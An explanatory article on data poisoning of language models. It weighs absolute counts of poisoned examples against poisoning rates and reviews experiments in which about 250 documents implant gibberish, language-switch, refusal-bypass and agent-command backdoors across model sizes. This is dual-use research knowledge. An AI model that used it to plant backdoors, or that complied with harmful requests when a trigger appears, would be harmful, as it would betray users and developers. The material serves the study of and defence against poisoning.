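# Absolute Example Counts and Data Fractions in Model Poisoning and Harmful Fine-Tuning

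## Poisoning, backdoors and two ways to measure the dose

In a data poisoning attack, someone writes or alters a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves in a way its developer did not intend. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, this takes no access to the developer's computers, because much of the training text comes from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, defines poisoning as the distribution of online content designed to corrupt a model's training data. Researchers have measured how much bad data an attacker needs in two ways, as a number of examples and as a share of all the training data. The choice of measure matters little when the dataset's size is fixed, but when datasets grow with model size, it determines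 whether large models look safer or more exposed than small ones.

Developers train language models in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most data. The model processes billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Each gradient step uses one batch of examples to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. The developer then puts the base model through further stages, called post-training, to turn it into an assistant or an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. For example, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put small models through three such stages: imitation of example answers, then training on pairs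 of a better and a worse answer, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with checkable results. Post-training usually includes safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

Fine-tuning, the broader term, covers any further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, whether by the developer or later by a customer through a paid service.

Poisoned examples can enter at any of these points, though not equally easily. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that access to post-training data gives an attacker more power, but that developers often check and curate this data by hand. It adds that nobody can verify a pretraining corpus document by document. Fine-tuning data is also vulnerable because developers often buy it from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Researchers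 have studied much less how practical that would be.

Many poisoning attacks aim to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, one of the first papers on the subject, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) poisoned a face recognition system. It identified different people as one chosen person when they wore a certain pair of reading glasses, and worked normally otherwise. In a language model the trigger is typically a word or phrase, though it can be a subtler feature of the text, such as its style.

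Studies of poisoning often use a harmless backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish whenever it meets an odd phrase. A model can learn this from a few hundred training documents that each contain the phrase followed by random characters. Anthropic published samples from one such model. Given the opening of a medical paper, the model continued fluently about drug dosage for patients with organ damage, but when the same opening ended with the trigger phrase, it produced a jumble of words and symbols in several languages. Researchers like this backdoor because it does little damage and they can measure it on a base model straight after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, by contrast, only shows reliably after further training for code generation.

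The usual score for a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs on which the model shows the implanted behaviour. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021), a survey of image-classification work, computes ASR on test inputs that all carry the trigger. It excludes inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class, so that correct classifications don't count as successful attacks. It also requires that accuracy on ordinary inputs stay about the same. Without this condition, a model that produced gibberish on every input would have an ASR of 100% for a backdoor meant to produce gibberish, even if the trigger had no effect.

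ASR figures from different papers are not directly comparable because the papers measure success differently. Zhang and colleagues count a response as gibberish when its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, exceeds 100. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports how much the trigger raises perplexity, not the share of responses that are gibberish, and treats a rise above 50 as success. Hu and colleagues sample 32 responses to each prompt and count a success if at least one shows the behaviour, because an attacker can try many times. This gives higher figures than sampling one response would.

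### Counts, tokens and rates

Let $N$ be the count, the absolute number of poisoned examples a model trains on, and let $D$ be the size of the whole training set. The poisoning rate is then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{N}{D}.$$

Guo and colleagues give the same formula but write the denominator as poisoned plus clean samples, counting all unpoisoned training data as clean.

For image datasets, $N$ and $D$ are both numbers of images. Text documents differ in length, so pretraining researchers usually state $D$ in tokens. If poisoned documents average $L$ tokens, the poisoning rate is $\varepsilon = NL/D$, and a given rate corresponds to $N = \varepsilon D/L$ poisoned documents.

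Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, which had 13 billion parameters (weights), on 260 billion tokens. They followed a rule of thumb from the 2022 Chinchilla study that training uses computing power most efficiently with about 20 tokens per parameter, and a dataset of that size is called compute-optimal. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. To poison 0.1% of the dataset, an attacker would have to insert 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of that length. Inserting 250 documents would add only 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016% of the total.

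The same conversion for all four of their model sizes, with 1,680 tokens to a document throughout, gives:

| Model size (parameters) | Compute-optimal dataset (tokens) | Documents needed for a rate of 0.1% | Rate that 250 documents amount to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | 0.0003% |
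| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

For a corpus of one trillion tokens, a rate of 0.1% would take nearly 600,000 documents.

Suppose an attack on the 600-million-parameter model needs 7,100 poisoned documents. If success depends on the poisoning rate, the same attack on the 13-billion-parameter model would need 155,000, because that model has almost 22 times as much clean data. The attacker's work would then grow in proportion to the corpus, and a developer would gain protection just by training on more text. If success depends on the count, the attack would still need 7,100 documents, which is less than 0.005% of the larger model's data. The attack would then get easier as the corpus grows, because the work stays the same while the corpus includes more pages that somebody could have tampered with. The required count might also grow as $D^b$, where $b$ is between 0 (only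 the count matters) and 1 (only the rate matters) and has to be determined by experiment.

If the total amount of training data is fixed, an experiment can't show whether the number or the fraction of poisoned examples matters, because halving one also halves the other. Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, and Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, so neither study can separate the two. Separating them requires changing the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. Souly and colleagues did this and found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs was nearly constant.

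It also matters whether the dose is counted in documents or in tokens. In their most dilute run, Hu and colleagues used 2,500 poisoned documents, at a rate of 0.0005%. That is ten times the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues, but the two doses are close in tokens, because 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens is 500,000 tokens, which implies only about 200 tokens per document. A document count alone doesn't show whether a model responds to the number of separate documents or to the amount of poisoned text. It also doesn't quite measure the attacker's effort. Anthropic argues that the main obstacle is getting any controlled page into the training set at all, and that an attacker who could guarantee one page could always make it longer.

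### The habit of reporting rates

Before late 2025, most researchers described poisoning attacks by their rate, meaning the fraction of the training data that was poisoned, a practice older than large language models. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2017 that earlier studies mostly assumed the attacker could supply a significant proportion of the training set, such as 20%, and objected that this was impractical for systems with large training sets. They reported their own results as counts, with 5 poisoned samples among about 600,000 for one kind of backdoor and around 50 for another. Those counts are roughly 0.0008% and 0.008% of the training set.

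Later image-classification work mostly went back to percentages. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) lists the fraction of poisoned samples among the factors that determine whether a model learns a backdoor. *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of backdoor triggers, measures the poisoning rate as the percentage of training images that carry the trigger, and tests rates from 0.5% to 2%. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a standard set of tests for attacks and defences, uses ratios from 0.1% to 10% and treats it as common sense that a higher ratio gives a higher attack success rate.

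Reporting the dose as a percentage was reasonable because these experiments ran on standard datasets of fixed size. CIFAR-10, one of the datasets in *BackdoorBench*, has 50,000 training images, so 0.1% is always 50 images and 10% is always 5,000. The *SoK* experiments replaced clean images with poisoned ones, instead of adding them, to keep the dataset the same size. When the size is fixed, "a higher rate works better" and "more examples work better" are the same finding, and the percentage is easy to read.

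Measuring the dose as a fraction of the data became a problem in pretraining, where $D$ grows with the model. Zhang and colleagues set their attacker's budget at 0.1%, or 1 billion tokens for every trillion in the corpus. They considered this realistic because earlier work had estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia at the moments when its contents are copied for public download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they drew on, so it alone could supply up to about 0.27%. A fraction is a reasonable measure for an attacker who controls a share of a source, but Wikipedia does not grow in proportion to training corpora, and most attackers can alter far less data.

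For everyone else, a fixed percentage of a large model's training data is an enormous volume of text. Souly and colleagues point out that if attacks required a constant share of the data, the practical risk would fall as models grew, since hardly anyone could produce and place that much material. Anthropic criticizes the method more bluntly, saying that experiments based on percentages include volumes of poisoned content that would likely never exist. Large models looked safer partly because researchers measured the poison as a percentage of the data rather than as a number of examples.

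Some older results look different when their percentages are converted to token counts. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate for their gibberish backdoor in tenfold steps and found that it still survived post-training at 0.001%. That is 1 million tokens out of 100 billion, about two and a half times the 420,000 tokens in 250 of the documents Souly and colleagues later used. The comparison is loose, because Zhang and colleagues measured their backdoor after post-training and Souly and colleagues measured theirs before it.

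Rates have not gone away. Vassilev, in a presentation for the US standards agency NIST, describes large-scale poisoning as feasible at about 0.001% of the data. Hu and colleagues, writing a year after the study by Souly and colleagues, still lead with 0.1%. For some questions the rate is also the right measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, ask how much worse a model gets at predicting ordinary clean text as more of its training data is corrupted. There is no trigger in their theory. The training data is a mixture,

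$$\mathcal{P}_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{P} + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{Q},$$

with $\mathcal{P}$ the distribution of clean text and $\mathcal{Q}$ that of the poison, a way of describing contaminated data that goes back to the statistics of the 1960s. In their experiments the loss of quality followed approximately a power of $\varepsilon$. Overall quality is an average over everything the model does, and it makes sense that it should depend on the make-up of everything the model read. A backdoor concerns what the model does with one rare kind of input.

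In a small fine-tuning set, the same amount of poisoned data can seem small as a count but large as a percentage. *PoisonForge* (2026) includes experiments with 10 poisoned examples, which make up 1% of the training set. In a set of 100,000 examples, the same ten would be 0.01%, and finding out whether they would still work would require an experiment.

### Backdoors and the general loss of refusals

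Two kinds of damage to a model's safety are easy to confuse. An attacker can implant a refusal backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present and refuse them otherwise. Souly and colleagues did this through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also weaken or remove refusals in general, so that the model complies with harmful requests from anyone, in any wording. The term "harmful fine-tuning" covers fine-tuning that has either effect.

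A refusal backdoor and a general loss of refusals call for different measurements. To show that a model has a refusal backdoor, researchers need a high attack success rate on harmful requests with the trigger and continued refusal of harmful requests without it. Souly and colleagues also tested similar phrases to see how precisely the model had learned the trigger. To measure a general loss of refusals, researchers need only the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

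Safety datasets, which pair harmful requests with refusals, work directly against an attempt to remove refusals altogether. Their examples are contradicting data: clean examples that show the opposite behaviour in the same context as the poisoned ones. They contradict a refusal backdoor at most indirectly, because none of them contains the trigger. A backdoor is also harder to detect in testing. A developer who tests a model on a list of harmful requests will notice if it has stopped refusing altogether, but not if it complies only when a prompt contains a phrase missing from the list.

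## Pretraining experiments: 250 documents across model sizes

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues left open whether larger language models are easier or harder to poison. They trained every model size on the same amount of text, and for some attacks they found no pattern by size, possibly because the models had not trained for long enough. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed and increased the amount of clean data with model size.

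### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on a compute-optimal amount of data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of model and dataset size. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset. They trained each of the 24 configurations with three different random seeds, producing 72 models. The 13-billion-parameter models alone required nine pretraining runs and 2.3 trillion training tokens, which few research groups could afford to repeat.

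All the poisoned documents taught the gibberish backdoor from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. Because these documents were placed randomly, a small and a large model have each processed about half of their poisoned documents halfway through training, but the large model has processed many times more clean text. Comparing models at equal progress therefore compares them at the same number of poisoned documents but very different poisoning rates.

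The measure of success is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 30 means that the tokens were, on average, about as hard to predict as a fair draw from 30 options. Souly and colleagues took 300 clean excerpts that the models had not trained on, let each model continue every excerpt with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations.

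The researchers judged by eye when the text had noticeably degraded, and set the threshold for success at a perplexity increase of 50. For the smallest model, that isn't far above the background. In the curves Anthropic published for the 600-million-parameter model, continuations after the trigger had a perplexity of roughly 50 to 100 before the backdoor took hold, against 25 to 50 for continuations without it. The exact threshold makes little difference, though, since the failed attacks stayed flat and the successful ones ended above 200. A more important limit is that the reported increase is an average. An increase of 240 could mean that all the continuations turned into gibberish or only some of them, so these results establish that a backdoor exists but not how often the trigger activates it.

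### What the counts did

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed in every configuration. With 250 or 500, it succeeded at every model size and with every amount of training data. The table gives the share of training tokens that 250 documents make up in each case, at 1,680 tokens per document, and the number of poisoned documents a model had been trained on when its perplexity began to rise. The last column is approximate because its values are read from Anthropic's curves.

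| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents | Poisoned documents seen when the backdoor appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 and 24 billion | 0.007%, 0.0035% and 0.0018% | about 150 to 250 |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 and 80 billion | 0.0021%, 0.001% and 0.0005% | about 100 to 200 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 100 to 125 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 100 to 125 |

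The share in the third column falls by a factor of more than 40 from top to bottom, yet the attack works in every row. Attacks with 100 documents failed. In a training set of 6 billion tokens, 100 documents make up 0.0028% of the data, which is 17 times the share at which 250 documents succeeded in the 13-billion-parameter model. If the share determined the outcome, the 100-document attack should have worked too.

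The same reversal appears within a single model size, so it does not depend on comparing models of different sizes. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the attack failed with 100 documents in 20 billion tokens, a rate of 0.0008%, but succeeded with 250 documents in 80 billion tokens, a rate of 0.0005%. The 600-million-parameter model shows the same pattern on 6 and 24 billion tokens. No threshold stated as a rate fits the results for either model.

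In the runs with 500 documents, the four compute-optimal models showed almost no effect for the first 20 to 25% of training. The effect then rose steeply in all four at about the same time, and they finished with increases between about 355 and 460. Their ranges overlap so much that the sizes are hard to tell apart. The models differed more in the runs with 250 documents. The effect rose first in the 2-billion-parameter model, at around 45% of training. The two largest models followed at 55 to 60% and eventually reached increases of 400 to 500. In the smallest model, the effect only began to rise at about 75% of training, and the final increase was about 240.

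So 250 documents was more than enough for the larger models and seems to have been close to the minimum for the smallest one. If Souly and colleagues had tried 180 documents, the attack might well have worked on the 13-billion-parameter model but failed on the 600-million-parameter one.

### A second backdoor, in a partly trained model

A gibberish backdoor is unusual because the model only has to stop producing sensible text. To check that the result didn't depend on this, Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German after the trigger, which changes the language but keeps the output fluent.

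A switch of language is easy to check at any point in training and doesn't depend much on how capable the model is. A backdoor that stops the model from refusing harmful requests would have been closer to the real concern, but it can't be measured until after safety training, because a base model continues harmful text with more harmful text whether or not the trigger is present.

To save money, the researchers continued training from existing checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) instead of training new models from scratch. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models published with their intermediate checkpoints and the state of the training process. With these, a researcher can continue the original run almost exactly as it went, apart from whatever they choose to change. The original run had 143,000 batches, each containing about 2.1 million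 tokens (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens).

In the main set of runs, training resumed from the halfway point, batch 71,000, on a mixture of clean and poisoned data. Souly and colleagues varied the density, which is the proportion of poisoned sequences within a poisoned batch, and the frequency of poisoned batches, from every step to every fifth step. Overall poisoning rates ran from 0.1% to 5%. The paper gives the length of the runs as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another, and the densities it lists (10%, 25% and 50%) could not produce a rate as low as 0.1%, so the results probably combine more than one set of experiments.

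Across all these settings, runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, even though the runs with low poisoning rates had processed up to 50 times as much clean data by that point. This is a much wider test of dilution with the model held fixed than the from-scratch runs, which varied the clean data only fourfold at any one model size. However, the poisoning rates were high. Even the lowest, 0.1%, is more than 600 times the rate of 250 documents in the 13-billion-parameter runs, and 300 steps cover only about 630 million tokens.

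#### Clean data that came before

The resumed runs varied the amount of clean data between poisoned examples, while a separate experiment varied the amount the model had trained on before any poisoning. Souly and colleagues took Pythia at batches 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 (roughly 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens into training) and trained each version on ten batches of only poisoned sequences. They used the same learning rate (the size of each weight update) for all three, because the original run lowered it as training went on, which would have skewed the comparison.

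All three models showed a high attack success rate after four batches. With each checkpoint's original learning rate, the number of batches needed was about the same, although results were noisier for the earliest checkpoint. A model trained on four times as much clean text was no harder to poison.

The paper also fits a formula to the Pythia results. Writing $k$ for the dose, which appears to be the number of fully poisoned batches, it is

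$$\mathrm{ASR}(k) = (4.7 \times 10^{-3})^{\,0.37^{k}}.$$

This gives about 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. The formula has no term for the amount of clean data. But it summarizes the experiment more than it adds evidence for the conclusion, because a search program picked it from a large family of formulas. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data or the permitted operations can produce a different equation.

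The poisoned Pythia models kept to English on prompts without the trigger, although they sometimes switched to German after a phrase that resembled it. A poisoned model scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks. With further training on clean data, the mistaken switches to German faded quickly, and the backdoor weakened more slowly.

#### When poisoned examples share a batch

The density of poisoned examples within a batch mattered as well as their total count. When more of the sequences in a batch were poisoned, the model needed more poisoned examples in total before the backdoor worked. At a given density, it needed the same number whether poisoned batches came at every step or at every fifth step with clean batches in between.

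Souly and colleagues hypothesize that to learn a backdoor, a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data as well as a certain number of poisoned examples. Putting 500 poisoned examples in one batch gives the model only one step toward the backdoor, while spreading them across 500 batches gives it 500 steps. They leave this hypothesis for others to test.

Their own results suggest that the number of training steps can't be the full explanation either. Denser batches implanted the backdoor in slightly fewer steps but used more poisoned examples. In the checkpoint experiment, four steps were enough, but they contained 4,096 poisoned sequences. It seems a model can learn a backdoor from many steps with few poisoned examples each or from a few steps with many, but nobody has measured the tradeoff between the two.

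In the from-scratch runs, the number of poisoned documents is almost the same as the number of gradient steps that include poison. If the batches were as large as Pythia's, 250 documents scattered over 12 billion tokens would land in about 245 different batches, and over 260 billion tokens practically every document would have its own batch. Souly and colleagues don't expect crowded batches in realistic attacks, because poison on the public web would also be spread thinly. Still, counts from runs with crowded batches shouldn't be compared directly with counts from runs where the poison is scattered, so the 4,096 sequences in the Pythia experiment are not evidence that switching languages is 16 times as hard to learn as producing gibberish.

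### How constant is near-constant?

The paper's title describes the number of poisoned examples as "near-constant". The AI Security Institute's short public summary, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, contrasts the result with the idea that the required number would increase with model or dataset size. The experiments clearly rule out an increase in proportion to the amount of data, but they are weaker evidence against a slow increase.

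Souly and colleagues tried only three counts, so the final results show only that each model's threshold is above 100 documents and no higher than 250. One model's threshold could be 110 and another's 240, and the attack would still fail at 100 and succeed at 250 on both.

It's possible to work out how much growth this leaves room for. Suppose, as before, that the required count grows as $D^b$ with the size of the training set. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 21.7 times as much data as the 600-million-parameter model on its compute-optimal dataset, and it needed less than 2.5 times as many poisoned documents. Therefore

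$$b < \frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 21.7} \approx 0.30.$$

The evidence against $b = 1$ is strong, because the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed more than 2,000 documents if only the rate mattered. But $b = 0.2$ would also fit the final results.

Plotted against the number of poisoned documents seen, the curves show the backdoor appearing after about 150 to 250 documents in the smallest model and about 100 to 125 in the two largest. If there is a trend, larger models need fewer poisoned documents, which favours the attacker. At 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor begins to appear after almost the same number of poisoned documents in the 250-document and 500-document runs, even though the 250-document runs had trained on about twice as much clean text by then.

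These curves only approximate what a finer set of experiments would show. A model that gets 120 poisoned documents spread over its entire training differs from one that reaches its 120th a quarter of the way through a run with 500. The first model has four times as much clean text between poisoned documents, and it gets no more poison once it has started to learn the backdoor. Training the two smaller models with, say, 125, 150, 175 and 200 documents would show where their thresholds are, and would take far less compute than another run at 13 billion parameters.

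#### Separating model size from data

The main runs also don't isolate the effect of dilution, because the models trained on more clean data were larger, and larger models tend to learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues note that greater size may make poisoning more effective while additional clean data slightly dampens it. If so, the number of poisoned documents needed would be constant only because the two effects cancel when developers train on about 20 tokens per parameter.

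The runs on half and double data test directly whether the required number of poisoned documents grows with the amount of data, but they cover only a fourfold range. Their final results alone only weakly constrain that growth, since they allow the required count to rise with about the two-thirds power of the data ($\ln 2.5 / \ln 4 \approx 0.66$). The curves are again more convincing. Within each model size, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents on all three datasets, with no sign that more clean text delayed it. The Pythia runs support the same conclusion.

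One comparison also isolates model size fairly well. The double-data run of the 600-million-parameter model used 24 billion tokens and the half-data run of the 2-billion-parameter model used 20 billion, so the two differed mainly in model size. The larger model learned the backdoor after about 100 to 200 poisoned documents and the smaller one after about 150 to 250. The ranges overlap, and a difference this small between charts is weak evidence, but it is consistent with larger models needing somewhat fewer examples.

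Hu and colleagues provide some independent evidence that model size affects poisoning. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens with the same 0.1% poison, to implant a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. After post-training, the more effective of their triggers had attack success rates of 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, in order of increasing model size. Dilution can't explain the difference, because the clean data and the amount of poison were both fixed. But because success was measured after post-training, the larger models may have learned the backdoor better or may only have retained it better.

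If model size and the amount of training data do have opposite effects, the least certain case is a small model trained on a very large dataset. The runs by Souly and colleagues used 10 to 40 tokens per parameter. The smallest model in the experiments by Hu and colleagues had about 167, and it resisted their attack best. This is only suggestive, because no one varied the amount of data while holding that model's dose fixed. A small model trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter might need noticeably more than 250 poisoned documents, but the published runs don't show whether it would.

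### Harder behaviours and larger models

The number of poisoned documents needed may stay constant across model sizes, but whether that number is 250 depends on the behaviour. The two behaviours in these experiments are about as simple as a backdoor can be, since a fixed phrase triggers a response that needs no judgment about the situation. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier work found it harder to make models write insecure code or bypass their safety training than to make them produce gibberish, and says it is unclear whether the same pattern will hold for those harder behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes poisoning through the data supply more plausible, but argues that 250 documents have not been shown to install a complicated policy for stealing data in a frontier model.

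The pretraining studies of 2026 mostly examined this question of harder behaviours, using models smaller than 13 billion parameters. In the most dilute run by Hu and colleagues, with 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts after post-training, even with 32 attempts at each. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 200 times higher, it did so on 20% of prompts. At 0.01%, the figure was 0.8%, lower than in the most dilute run. Hu and colleagues attributed this to noise, since each run had only one seed.

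This experiment differed too much from the 250-document experiments to count as a failed replication. It tested a different behaviour, used shorter documents and the weaker of its two triggers, and scored the backdoor only after three further stages of training. The total amount of data was also fixed, so the drop from 20% to about 1% doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data mattered. The result does show that 250 documents can't be assumed to be enough for a more demanding backdoor.

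The same experiments show that the contents of the documents matter greatly. Hu and colleagues wrote their poison in two styles and inserted each at a rate of 0.1%. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the more effective trigger, one style led to a final attack success rate of 92.7% and the other to 3.2%. A threshold stated as a number of documents therefore applies only to documents of a certain kind, and a better-designed attack could lower it. Souly and colleagues got the figure of 250 using a simple attack from earlier work, and they did not try to find the smallest number of documents that would work.

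*SilentCall* (2026), a fine-tuning study, varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs to implant a backdoor that makes an agent call a tool without the user's knowledge. Whether the backdoor took hold again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, but the threshold was higher, between 750 and 1,000 examples. That threshold can't be applied to pretraining, which differs from fine-tuning in several ways. The result does make it plausible that a more complex behaviour requires more poisoned examples, while their share of the data still doesn't matter.

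Some effects of poisoned data may not have a threshold. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to shift which of two entities a model prefers in its answers by planting text like that found in public discussions. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised the preference for the attacker's choice by 3 percentage points, 0.01% raised it by 9.5 and 0.1% raised it by 18.6. The effect grew gradually with the dose, unlike the sudden jump in the gibberish runs. Before fine-tuning, it was roughly stable across model sizes. But Graf and colleagues set the dose as a fraction of the training tokens, so their results don't show what a fixed number of documents would do in a larger model.

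The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments has 13 billion parameters, and all the models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch are dense, meaning that they use every parameter to process every token. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that frontier models are far larger and often have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. These experiments don't show whether a rare backdoor is easier or harder for such a model to learn.

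A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 58 times what the 13-billion-parameter models were trained on. If the number of documents needed grows with the amount of data as fast as the final results allow ($b = 0.3$), poisoning that corpus would take about 840 documents instead of 250. If attacks needed a constant rate, it would take about 14,400. The figure of 840 is a rough upper estimate, good to an order of magnitude at best, because it assumes that the trend continues well beyond the tested range and that the attack still only aims to make the model produce gibberish. Even if the required number grows this way instead of staying constant, an attacker would have to write only hundreds of documents in a corpus of billions.

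## Backdoors in fine-tuning data: how many examples they take

Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, so researchers can vary the amount of clean data much more widely. Souly and colleagues used datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter assistant whose weights Meta publishes, and GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through a paid service. In both models, the backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the size of the dataset made little difference.

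### A hundredfold change in clean data

The simpler experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo and a language-switch backdoor like the one in the Pythia runs. Souly and colleagues built datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 English question-and-answer pairs. They poisoned some of the pairs by adding the trigger to the question and translating the answer into German. The model trained on each dataset once, with one gradient step per example. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05 to 0.09% of the largest.

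At the smallest dataset's rate, the attack would have needed at least 5,000 examples in the largest. The results also leave little room for slower growth. Suppose again that the required count grows as $D^b$, with $D$ now the number of training examples. The count rose at most from 50 to 90 while the data grew a hundredfold, so

$$b \le \frac{\ln (90/50)}{\ln 100} \approx 0.13.$$

The final results of the pretraining runs only show that $b$ is below about 0.30. But the tighter bound comes from few runs. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two or three models for each count at the two smaller dataset sizes, and one or two at 100,000 examples.

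Their other fine-tuning experiment implanted a refusal backdoor. The training data had three parts: harmless instructions with ordinary answers, harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer, and harmful requests without the trigger and a refusal. The researchers used only harmful requests that the model would normally refuse, and GPT-4o judged whether each response complied. They trained Llama for one pass over the data in batches of 32, and ran each setting five times.

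The attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples and differed little between datasets of 1,000 and 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples than Llama. Souly and colleagues couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish details of its fine-tuning service. They suggest that the service may use a different training method or learning rate, or that the difference in model size may matter.

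The backdoor was fairly precise. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that didn't. It also complied with 7% of requests that contained a phrase similar to the trigger.

That model did get worse at other things. Its accuracy on 100 school-level science questions fell from 95% before fine-tuning to 75% after, and its refusal rate on harmless questions that sounded harmful rose from 6% to 39%. But a Llama model fine-tuned without any poison scored only 50% on the science questions and refused 29% of the harmless questions that sounded harmful. Accuracy fell partly because the fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions, and the models often failed to answer with a letter. A developer who noticed these changes would have good reason to blame the fine-tuning data in general rather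 than suspect a backdoor.

### Which clean data grew

Souly and colleagues always included exactly as many refusals as poisoned examples, which limits what their refusal experiments show. With 100 poisoned examples, a dataset of 1,000 had 100 refusals and 800 harmless instructions, while a dataset of 100,000 still had 100 refusals but 99,800 harmless instructions.

So all the added clean data consisted of ordinary instructions, which did not contradict the backdoor because they don't show a model how to respond to a harmful request, with or without the trigger. Half of the harmful requests were poisoned in every run. Because that share never changed, these runs could not show whether success depended on it rather than on the number of poisoned requests.

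In practice, a developer's safety data might include thousands of refusals, compared with an attacker's few dozen examples. The Llama runs don't show how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to implant the backdoor with that many refusals in the data. The refusals might even help the attacker by teaching the model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger is present. Without them, the poisoned examples might make the model less likely to refuse even when the trigger is absent.

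The language-switch runs give some indirect evidence, because they had no such matching. Every clean example in those runs was a question without the trigger, answered in English, so it showed the normal behaviour in a context very similar to the poisoned one. At the point where the attack began to work, clean examples outnumbered poisoned ones by 10 to 20 to one in the smallest dataset and by more than 1,000 to one in the largest, yet the required number of poisoned examples hardly changed. Extra refusals without the trigger would therefore plausibly do little to stop a refusal backdoor either. But the two cases may differ, because Llama had already had extensive safety training, whereas nobody trains a model specifically not to switch to German.

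### Learning rate and placement

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the developer trains the model, and the learning rate had the clearest effect. OpenAI's service lets customers scale the learning rate with a multiplier, which Souly and colleagues set to 2 in their main language-switch runs. In separate runs with 1,000 training examples, they varied the multiplier from 1 to 16. The attack needed 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success at the lowest setting and 20 at the highest. In runs with 10,000 training examples, attacks on Llama also needed fewer poisoned examples at higher learning rates.

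A higher learning rate should reduce the number of poisoned examples needed, because each example changes the weights more. The reduction was less than proportional, with a learning rate 16 times as high reducing the number by a factor of 4.5. Increasing the amount of clean data a hundredfold had a much smaller effect, changing the number by a factor of 1.8 at most. A count reported without the learning rate is therefore hard to apply to another training run, even for the same model and backdoor.

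The position of the poisoned examples in the training order also matters. Souly and colleagues shuffled them evenly into the rest of the data in most runs, but in others they moved all the harmful requests, both poisoned and refused, to the beginning or end of training. Spreading the examples evenly worked best, though putting them at the end worked about as well when there were at least 100 poisoned examples. Putting them at the beginning was mostly ineffective because the harmless instructions that followed gradually weakened the backdoor.

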